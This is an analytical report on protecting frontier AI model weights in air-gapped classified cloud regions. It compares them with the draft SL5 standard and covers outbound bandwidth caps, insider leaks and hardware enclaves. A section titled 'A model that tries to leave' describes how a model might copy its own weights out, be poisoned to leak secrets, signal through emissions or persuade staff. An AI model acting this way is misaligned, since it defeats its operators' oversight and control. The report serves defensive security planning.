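The air gap does not stop someone who has physical possession of a disk. The building is mainly meant to control physical access. A data centre in Chicago was broken into four times in two years, and in one break-in thieves incapacitated a guard and took server equipment. Solid walls, alarms and armed guards should stop such break-ins. They also make it harder to plant a device such as the $180 USB cable that, according to RAND, gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. Clearances moderately reduce the risk from cleaners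 and repair technicians, who have plausible reasons to be near the servers.

Computers give off stray signals, such as radio waves, sounds and changes in power use, but these carry too little information to be a practical way to steal a whole model. At an assumed 1,000 bits per second, stealing a terabyte would take about 250 years. A 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second, though the thief would still need the encrypted file. RAND describes an experiment in which researchers used $3,000 of equipment to extract keys from outside a room.

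An air gap doesn't stop a computer from radiating signals that a nearby receiver could pick up. Shielding directly addresses this, so a shielded building gets a large rating, but not every SCIF needs shielding. Clearances help slightly by keeping some people with receivers away from the equipment.

The last route uses the model's outputs instead of the file. Someone can ask a model a very large number of questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Researchers have also used ordinary access to several OpenAI models to recover one layer of their weights. RAND's experts described extracting a full set of weights this way as anything from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

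An air gap keeps the public from querying the model, which justifies a large rating against attempts to copy it by collecting its answers. Clearances help moderately because every user is vetted and has a named account, so millions of odd questions would be hard to explain. The building's rules on devices make it slightly harder to take the answers home. But if the developer sells the same model on the internet, anyone trying to copy it will use that version.

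### The record of isolated networks

In 2008, malware called Agent.btz infected unclassified and classified US military networks. RAND traces it to a USB device that someone found in a parking lot on a base in the Middle East. Controls on removable media failed, because military computers accepted a drive of unknown origin. The infection led to the creation of US Cyber Command. No public account establishes how much information, if any, left the classified networks.

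Other malware has crossed air gaps in the same way. The security company ESET found 17 sets of malicious tools that attacked isolated networks over 15 years. All used USB devices, and ESET suspected that states were behind every one. Many went undetected for years, so the true number is probably higher. Still, the count is tiny compared with the number of ordinary intrusions, which supports the large rating against remote attackers. ESET's findings also suggest that the exceptions come from the states a frontier lab would worry about most.

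Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, which had no internet connection. It used at least four zero-days. RAND cites Yahoo News reports that a mechanic brought Stuxnet in on a USB device, and that the operation involved several front companies and attacks on five vendors. If so, the plant mainly failed to control outside suppliers and the equipment their staff brought in.

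The Stuxnet attackers wanted to break machines, so they did not need to send out a large file. Stuxnet is therefore good evidence for isolation's low ratings against corruption, but weaker evidence about theft. Someone with the same access to a model could have damaged it much more easily than they could have copied a terabyte out of the network.

The three best-known recent leaks came from people with clearances:

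- Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. Need-to-know limits failed, since an analyst in Baghdad could read diplomatic cables from around the world. So did the controls on copying files to portable media.
- Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of Top Secret documents in 2013. Supervision of system administrators failed, because one person could collect and remove the files without a colleague's approval. The NSA later announced a two-person rule for such work.
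- Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Air National Guard who maintained computer systems, posted classified material on the chat service Discord in 2022 and 2023. His superiors had caught him looking at intelligence he didn't need and told him to stop. They failed to follow up, and he kept his access.

The networks' separation from the internet worked as designed in all three cases but made no difference. Clearances also failed, in that investigators had approved all three people. RAND also mentions Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who said he spied for money.

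These cases are a few famous failures among millions of cleared people, so they don't show that clearances are worthless. Nobody knows how many spies the process turned away. A moderate rating seems fair, especially since an ordinary AI company has less information about its staff than the government does.

Model weights would also be harder to leak than most documents. Teixeira could type up or photograph what he read, but a trillion-parameter model would fill 200 million pages at 5,000 numbers a page. A thief would need to copy the file onto a drive, as Manning and Snowden did with documents. A region that blocks portable drives and limits who can read the weights would prevent much of that copying. The operator has to put both measures in place, because an air gap alone does not provide them.

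In a more recent case, separation does seem to have helped. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a November breach of a system belonging to the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A person familiar with the matter said the breach had not affected classified systems. That claim comes from only one unnamed source soon after the event, but it is what one would expect if the networks have no ordinary connection.

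### Weak systems behind an air gap

On June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing about a test of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released to only a few customers because of its hacking ability. Warner said that "this tool broke into almost all of our classified systems", and did so "not in weeks but in hours". He attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

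Twelve days later, an unnamed US official confirmed a more limited version to the Associated Press. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports that Anthropic worked with intelligence agencies on the test and that Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official said this did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

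The official confirmed that the model found flaws, but not that it broke in. Warner may have simplified what Rudd told him, or the official may have left something out. Neither account quotes Rudd directly. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the agencies were testing their own defences and that nobody claims an outsider compromised a real system. It is unclear which systems they tested, or whether these included the commercial cloud regions.

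Even the limited version shows that a network can be separate from the internet and still have weak systems inside. The testers presumably started with access that a foreign hacker would first have to obtain. Once an attacker has that access, through a stolen login or an infected drive, the strength of the air gap matters little, and security depends mostly on what software the operator has installed and how well the operator has maintained it.

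Isolation can make maintenance worse. Fixes arrive later, and operators may feel less urgency about flaws that nobody on the internet can reach. Classified networks also run a lot of ordinary software. NSANet, the NSA's classified communications network, went down in November 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the outage to efforts to patch PHP, a common program for running websites. There were no immediate signs of a cyberattack. The agency was at least trying to fix its software, but the outage shows that patching can take down a classified network.

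Attackers may soon have tools as good as Mythos, if they don't already. According to Finley, more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. Many of them already used other models, including open ones, for security work.

Defenders inside a region have an advantage because they can give a model the source code and full descriptions of their systems, while an intruder has to work with partial information. Malware on an isolated network also can't easily use a powerful model on the internet. An intruder with a stolen login might use the model inside the region instead, so an agency that installs a frontier model there should probably restrict its use for hacking, even by people with clearances.

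### Other copies of the same weights

A thief needs only one copy of a model and will normally choose the one that is easiest to steal. RAND warns about backups, researchers' temporary copies and files left over from training, which the security team may not know exist. Other sensitive data has been exposed this way, as when someone stole a laptop on which a Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept records on 17.5 million people.

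Suppose a copy of the weights in a public cloud has a 20% chance of theft over some period, and an isolated copy has a 2% chance. These numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured either risk. If the two risks are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy is:

1 − (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.02) = 1 − 0.784 = 0.216, or 21.6%

The isolated copy makes theft slightly more likely because it gives attackers one more target. The next table applies the same assumptions to several arrangements.

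| Where the developer keeps the weights | Chance that a thief gets a copy |
|---|---|
| Public cloud only | 20% |
| Public cloud and one isolated region | 21.6% |
| Public cloud and an isolated region that nobody can rob | 20% |
| Public cloud with half the risk, and one isolated region | 11.8% |
| Two isolated regions only | 4.0% |
| One isolated region only | 2% |

Making the isolated copy perfectly secure would reduce the combined risk by 1.6 percentage points, while halving the risk to the public copy would reduce it by almost ten. A developer that sells a model on the internet should therefore spend most of its security budget on protecting the public copy, even if it also has an excellent classified deployment.

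The risks probably aren't independent. A dishonest employee at the developer might have access to both copies, or both might run on software with the same flaw. Overlap like this brings the combined figure closer to 20%, but that figure can't fall below the risk to the public copy.

The benefit of the 2% applies only to exclusive storage, where the isolated copy is the only one, and that is hard to achieve. The models now in classified regions came from their developers' ordinary data centres, outside the air gap. A lab would have to train the model in isolation or find and delete every earlier version. It would also have to give up serving the model to the public, so exclusive storage mainly suits a model that the lab hasn't released yet.

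Isolating a model that an agency has trained on secret documents is useful even if the original model is widely sold, because a thief who wants those secrets can't get them from the public version. Someone who only wants a capable model would still take the public one.

### Ideas outside the weights

A lab can lose much of its lead even if no one steals its model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier framework to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new architecture, a way of cleaning training data or a method for running a model on fewer chips. These exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, so a lab can't isolate them in one place.

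Such ideas are worth a lot. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months because of better methods. Two years of progress at that rate would be three halvings:

(1/2)³ = 1/8

A competitor that stole two years' worth of ideas could therefore reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing power. It would still need chips, data and skilled engineers to use the ideas, whereas stolen weights are ready to run. But a stolen model slowly goes out of date, while a good training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards.

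Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to steal these ideas, six of them new to the framework. The new ones include drawing information out of someone in conversation, reading a screen over a person's shoulder and learning from former employees. The 20 experts they consulted were most concerned about human sources. Some of the most valuable ideas are also the easiest to pass on. For example, the attention mechanism behind modern language models is compact enough that someone could learn it by overhearing a phone call.

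A classified region that only serves a finished model would protect very few of a developer's research ideas, because the researchers work somewhere else. It might protect some ideas indirectly, since weights can reveal part of how a developer made them. If the research itself moved inside, the air gap would keep hackers away from the code and documents, and clearances would make deliberate leaks less likely. But researchers would still remember the ideas when they left the facility, and some would eventually move to other employers.

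The strictest level in the framework by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues goes much further than an air gap. It bans remote work on the protected ideas, restricts researchers' travel and includes living quarters on site. It also bars anyone with access to one of the most sensitive groups of ideas from having access to another. The last rule is especially awkward for AI research, which often depends on combining ideas from different areas. The experts disagreed about whether the benefits justify such restrictions. They also disagreed about measures such as shielding and soundproofing, which people from the intelligence world mostly considered essential and some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted.

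A lab could reasonably protect its weights more strongly than its ideas, since weights are easier to keep in one place. But anyone who promises that isolation will preserve a lab's lead should explain how it would keep the ideas from leaking.

### A model that tries to leave

The attacks described so far start with a person, but the model could also be a threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an attacker might poison a model's training data so that it collects and sends out secrets when triggered. A coding assistant with broad access might also accidentally show people material from compartments they aren't allowed to see.

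A more speculative worry is that a capable model might try to copy its own weights somewhere its operators can't control it. An air gap would block the obvious destination, a rented server on the internet. The model might still look for other computers on the classified network, but few are likely to have enough memory and accelerators to run it. To get its weights off that network, it would probably have to exploit an approved transfer route or persuade someone to help.

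In this situation the model is like an unvetted insider. The people it might try to persuade have clearances, but no background investigation can establish what a model will do. A shielded building would block some unusual ways of sending a signal, though these seem a minor concern for a file this large. If the model is also good at finding software flaws, the weaknesses that the Mythos test exposed would also matter.

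A model's opportunities to start an escape depend largely on what the operator lets it do. A model that only answers questions and can't read its own weights file has few, while an agent that can run code, move files and send messages across the region has many more. Agencies want agents because agents can do more of the work, so operators will probably face pressure to grant those permissions before anyone knows how well the controls work.

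## How a classified region compares with the draft standard for protecting weights

A classified region already has two expensive protections in the draft SL5 standard, a hardened building and government-vetted staff. On the public record, it lacks a hardware limit on how much data can leave, which is the protection that does most to stop a thief from copying a model. An operator could probably add that limit in months, but accelerators that meet the standard will take years.

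### Five levels and a first draft

RAND grades weight security from SL1 to SL5, according to the strongest attacker that the defences would probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals looking for easy targets
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- SL4: the ordinary operations of the most capable states
- SL5: those states' top-priority operations

In a May 2025 conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The estimate was informal, since the labs did not publish their own ratings.

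Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force with Philip Reiner, who runs the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group has more than 50 participants, including chip providers, data centre operators and decision-makers from AI labs. Thiergart and Reiner wrote the draft standard with Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio and a sixth author credited only as Guy. They published version 0.1 in March 2026. The web copy, which they updated on June 4, is still version 0.1 and has 43 security requirements in ten groups.

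The assumed attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 experts whose knowledge is years ahead of what is public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, almost 13 times the reported cost of training GPT-4. The operation can also use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

The task force wants labs to have the option of this level of security by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 therefore covers only what needs years of planning, mainly buildings, chips and staff. It claims only that SL5 defences "could plausibly thwart" such an attacker.

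The full version of SL5 will build on IL6. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online tool for choosing among the requirements, describes IL6 as four sets of rules, each overriding the earlier ones where they conflict. SL5 changes some of the selections in those rules and adds new requirements. A provider with an IL6 region has therefore done much of the groundwork for the eventual standard.

### Requirement by requirement

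In the next table, "lacking" means that no public rule or product page promises the protection. A provider might have it without saying so.

| Requirement | What the draft asks for | What a classified region has | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped network | No connection to any outside network | No internet, but a permanent link to SIPRNet or JWICS | In part |
| ICD 705 building | The parts of ICD 705 that fit the threat, with shielding | ICD 705 buildings, certainly for Top Secret; shielding not public | Supplied |
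| Vetted staff | Private vetting in five tiers | Government clearances | Supplied |
| Inner weight enclave | A separate network for every system with direct access to weights | Storage and a control plane that tenants share | Lacking |
| Signed code only | Accelerators that refuse unsigned code | Signature checks on imported packages, but tenants run their own code | In part |
| Outbound limit | A cap in hardware on data leaving the enclave | Firewalls and intrusion detection | Lacking |
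| Encrypted links between chips | Encryption of all traffic between accelerators | Whatever the commercial chips offer | Lacking |
| Tamper protection | Chips that resist or detect physical attack | Guards and alarms around commercial chips | In part |

The region's clearest advantage is probably its building. A government official accredits a SCIF, while under the draft standard a lab's own chief security officer or site manager would accredit its facility. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question.

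The draft is stricter than normal government practice in two places, one of which is cabling. Ordinary SCIF rules require hardened, alarmed conduits only for cables that carry unencrypted traffic, and a classified region can send encrypted traffic over commercial fibre. The draft requires these conduits for every cable that leaves a weight enclave's protected area, even if the traffic is encrypted.

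The draft also calls for keeping the servers that hold the weights in shielded racks inside a shielded building. The racks must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, cutting their power by a factor of ten billion. The shielding is partly a precaution against the model itself, since an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying a computer's emissions.

### Vetting without the government

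A lab can't give anyone a security clearance, so the draft standard uses five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire, which the lab checks against the sources a company can lawfully use. At the top two levels, the lab also interviews the applicant and people who know them. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the bottom level and every 13 months at the top.

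The obligations also increase. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts, those at SenL-4 must give notice of travel, and custodians accept restrictions on what they do after they leave. Only custodians can enter the protected areas without an escort, so even staff at SenL-4 need one.

Government investigators can use sources a company can't, so the clearance process is probably better at finding a foreign agent. But the private system can cover foreign nationals, whom IL6 excludes, although the task force hasn't settled how to screen them to an equivalent standard. The private system also relies less on accurate vetting, because important operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian. Requiring clearances doesn't impose a two-person rule, so an operator would have to add one to the region.

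Closely monitoring staff might also be hard. Thiergart and colleagues single out privacy laws in Illinois and California, where many of the researchers live.

### The weight enclave

A weight enclave is a small isolated network inside a larger isolated network. Training, serving, fine-tuning and research on the model's internals happen in the enclave because they need direct access to the weights. All other work happens in the outer network. A researcher or program there sends a prompt to the enclave, whose machines run the model and return only the answer.

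A cloud region, by contrast, has shared storage and a shared control plane. A managed service such as Amazon's Bedrock looks like an enclave to its customers, who never receive the weights file, but it constrains only them. The draft standard is also meant to stop an intruder who has taken over the provider's own machines.

To build an enclave in an existing region, the operator would have to give the model its own accelerators, storage and management software on a separate network, and apply the draft's ban on interactive programming inside the enclave. A large model already occupies whole servers, so separating the accelerators shouldn't be too difficult. Separating the management software would be harder, because a cloud's efficiency comes largely from managing everything together.

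### How long a capped connection takes to leak a model

An outbound limit is a hardware-enforced cap on how much data can leave the enclave per unit of time. In 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggested that, because weights are so large, a defender might set the limit low enough to keep them in but high enough to let the model's answers out, even if an attacker controls every server behind it.

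For the one-terabyte model, or 8 trillion bits, and a cap of 1 megabit per second:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

At 100 kilobits per second, a full copy takes about 2.5 years, by which time the model would be several generations old.

To find out how much service each cap allows, the answers have to be in bits too. Language models choose each token from a fixed list. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, use a list of 100,277 tokens, and identifying one entry takes log₂(100,277), or about 17 bits. In their tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote an average of 1,083 tokens to answer a problem from a mathematics competition:

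1,083 × 17 = 18,411 bits

The table uses that as the size of a long answer.

| Outbound cap | Time to leak one terabyte | Tokens per second | Long answers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 588,000 | 47 million |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 58,800 | 4.7 million |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 5,880 | 469,000 |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 588 | 47,000 |

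A thousand analysts who each requested a hundred long answers a day would use about a fifth of the capacity at 100 kilobits per second, which leaves room for busy hours and network overhead. Thiergart asked in the 2025 talk whether labs could keep serving models at all at SL5. The bandwidth would be sufficient for a limited group of users.

Weights can be compressed, so an operator should set the cap with a margin below what these figures suggest.

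The thief also has to share the connection. If legitimate answers fill 80% of a 1-megabit link, only 200 kilobits per second are free, and copying the weights takes 463 days. To go faster, the thief would have to block real answers, which users would notice.

Outbound limits suit a classified region, with its modest number of users, far better than the data centres that serve the public. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a post about the research by Rinberg and colleagues, gives a guess that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day. A cap high enough to allow all that text would also let a one-terabyte model out in a day. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of a hundred to change the conclusion.

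Caps on outgoing data don't suit every use of an isolated model. If a lab ran 10,000 AI research agents that each wrote 50 tokens a second, sending all that text out of the enclave would take 8.5 megabits per second. A cap at that rate would allow a full copy of the weights to leave in 11 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the model's heaviest users inside the enclave, or sending out only finished results, not its intermediate reasoning. The strongest model could also just plan an experiment, and weaker models outside the enclave could carry it out.

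One attraction of a cap is its simplicity. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses a related kind of limit that depends only on the amount and rate of communication, not its content. A device enforcing such a limit could count the bits leaving a classified system without reading the data. Because it doesn't need to recognize an attack, it also works against new methods.

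A bandwidth cap does little to protect small files. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* puts a typical adapter, an add-on that an agency might train on secret reports, at 10 to 200 megabytes. At 1 megabit per second, a 100-megabyte adapter would leave in 13 minutes and an encryption key in less than a second. The cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a portable drive, so the draft standard combines it with vetting and two-person rules.

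At least one lab already uses a version of this idea in its ordinary data centres, although no public rule requires it of a Secret cloud. In May 2025, Anthropic listed outbound bandwidth controls and two-party authorization among its measures to protect weights from non-state attackers.

### Squeezing the answers

If legitimate answers took fewer bits, an operator could lower the cap without cutting the service. Rinberg and colleagues tested three ways to reduce the number of bits.

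The first method compresses text without loss. The sender and the receiver both run the same small language model, which predicts each next token. The better the prediction, the less the sender has to transmit. A token to which the model assigns probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of 50% takes one bit and one with a probability of 0.1% takes about ten. On a large set of real chatbot conversations, this reduced the text to 18% of its original size. Adapters trained on particular topics reduced it to 9%, or 10% when a program chose the adapter from the user's prompt alone.

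In the second method, the large model rewrites its answer as briefly as it can before compression. This reduced mathematics and programming answers to 3–4% of their original size. The user receives a shorter answer, which may be fine for a calculation but less so for an explanation.

The third is like the game of twenty questions. A small model outside the boundary attempts the problem, asks the large model inside ten yes-or-no questions, and uses the one-bit replies to revise its answer. Rinberg and colleagues report that this closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones.

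Those figures overstate how much the large model helped. On the easier benchmarks, the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from checking its own work. On grade-school mathematics problems that only the small model had failed, it corrected 19% alone and 23% with the large model's help. On competition mathematics, it did slightly better alone. The large model also had the correct answer when it replied, which it wouldn't have in real use.

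The first method is closest to being useful. If it shrank answers to a tenth of their size, an operator could serve those 469,000 long answers a day through 10 kilobits per second instead of 100, and leaking the model would take 25 years instead of 2.5. But both ends must compute exactly the same predictions, and small differences between chips can make a message impossible to decode. An insider could also use the same methods to push more stolen text through the same cap. Labs that serve the public have more to gain from these methods than a classified region with a few thousand users, which could probably manage without them, at least at first.

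### One site per enclave

Each enclave must fit in a single facility. A lab can have several enclaves, but it may not connect them directly over a network. Any transfer too large for the outbound limit has to go by encrypted drive.

This has little effect on serving, because the operator carries a copy of the weights to each site and the sites work independently. It hinders large-scale training much more, because the machines constantly exchange updates. If each update takes two bytes per parameter, one exchange for a trillion-parameter model is 2 terabytes, which would take 185 days to send at 1 megabit per second.

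Delivering drives is faster than that but still slow. If a training run updates the weights every ten seconds and drives arrive once a day, each site would make 8,640 updates between exchanges, and the copies would drift apart. Reinforcement learning needs less frequent coordination, and Thiergart and colleagues tentatively suggest daily exchanges for it.

So in practice, a training run could be no larger than one site allows, which would matter if Amazon spreads its planned government capacity across several regions.

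Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose using the same effect deliberately. They describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside, which can carry text answers but not training updates. Inspectors could then be fairly confident that the group was not part of a large training run elsewhere. Slow outside links make it hard to train one model across several sites, which is useful for arms control but hurts a lab bound by the single-site rule.

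### Why the host machine can still read the weights

An accelerator sits in a server with an ordinary processor, called the host. The host runs the operating system, loads the weights and sends calculations to the accelerator. An attacker who takes over the host can try to read the accelerator's memory or make the accelerator copy the weights somewhere less protected.

The draft standard's answer is an accelerator that doesn't trust its host. Loading and running a model would work roughly like this:

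1. When the accelerator starts, it measures its own built-in software and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer put in the chip.
2. The system that holds the weights checks the signature, then sends the weights in encrypted form.
3. The accelerator blocks the host from part of its memory and decrypts the weights there.
4. It runs only signed code, and encrypts whatever it sends to other accelerators.
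5. It encrypts the results before it lets the host touch that memory again.

Commercial chips do some of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the host's own processor both to keep the host out of memory and to check the code. Someone who breaks into that area may therefore also get the weights. Chip makers also don't promise that their hardware will resist an attacker who physically opens it to reach the decrypted weights.

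Signing the code doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a hijacked host could run individually harmless operations in an order that leaks data. For example, one approved operation might copy a block of weights into a workspace, and another might export the workspace as if it held an answer. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, has the accelerator check the sequence of tasks and doesn't rely on the host's processor for security. A lab could also merge many small operations into a few large ones and test each of those for leaks. That wouldn't require the chip maker's help, but it would complicate the software.

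*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposal from the software company OPAQUE. OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, so it doesn't yet show that the standard would restrict weights to approved hardware.

A classified region's guards and cleared technicians compensate for some of this, because few people could get near a chip with the right tools. They don't help against an attacker who reaches the host over SIPRNet. The only chips Microsoft has named in its classified clouds are H200s, a generation older than Blackwell. New security features have to go into a chip's design before manufacture, so the features available to a region in 2029 depend on what chip makers are designing now.

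### What the authors have not settled

Thiergart and colleagues highlight three open questions. The first is whether private vetting can ever be good enough against this attacker, or whether labs will need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. A classified region mostly avoids this problem.

A classified region has no such advantage on the second question, how to screen incoming data for hostile content. The draft treats poisoned training text as a kind of malicious code. Under the draft, operators would also record which version of the screening software checked each item, so that they can recheck old data when the software improves.

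The third concerns long-distance network links. The draft allows them between parts of the outer network if traffic passes through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose it. The draft leaves open whether even this would hold against the most capable states. Government networks can use devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard, which private companies normally can't use. But SIPRNet and JWICS consist largely of long-distance links, so the doubt, if justified, also applies to some extent to a classified region, especially one that copies weights to a second site over the network.

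The draft also gives no figure for the outbound limit. Each operator is supposed to work one out from the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

### Government, private or mixed

In a proposal published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the team behind RAND's security levels asserts that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the top operations of the most capable states. This claim presumably covers the classified regions.

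The proposal starts with small government pilot sites that serve models but don't train them. The pilot sites could also take in a model if its developer realizes only after training how important it is. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as contractors run the nuclear weapons laboratories.

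The main argument for government involvement is that developers have little commercial reason to pay for defences against some attacks. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer loses nothing in peacetime, and a lab that pays to prevent this may fall behind rivals that don't. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, likewise argue that Washington should treat the labs' security as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision.

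Thiergart agrees that SL5 needs the government but doubts that the government's usual methods would work for AI labs. Thiergart cites slow clearances, citizenship rules and engineers' reluctance to move to a data centre in the desert. Thiergart also predicted in the talk that the strict division of information normal in secret programmes would reduce productivity too much. These objections apply mostly to research and matter much less for a site that only serves a finished model, where a few dozen cleared operators might be enough.

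Ownership of the site also affects who controls the model. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a lab might hesitate to put the only copy of its best model in a government-owned building. The government might not want to spend billions on a site where a company could refuse it service.

A mixture therefore seems more workable than either extreme for training and research. The lab would own and run the site, and the government would supply what a company can't get by itself, such as better vetting, NSA-certified encryption and warnings about specific spies. IFP also proposes that teams from the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' logins. Those tests would be just as useful at a private site and would provide some of the outside assurance that self-certification lacks.

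An existing classified region is a reasonable place for the first pilot if the goal is to serve government users. IFP wants officials to study which government and commercial facilities they could convert, and a classified region already has the building, cleared staff and customers. The operator would need to give one model its own enclave, put a 100-kilobit cap on outbound data, and then let the NSA's testers try to steal the weights.
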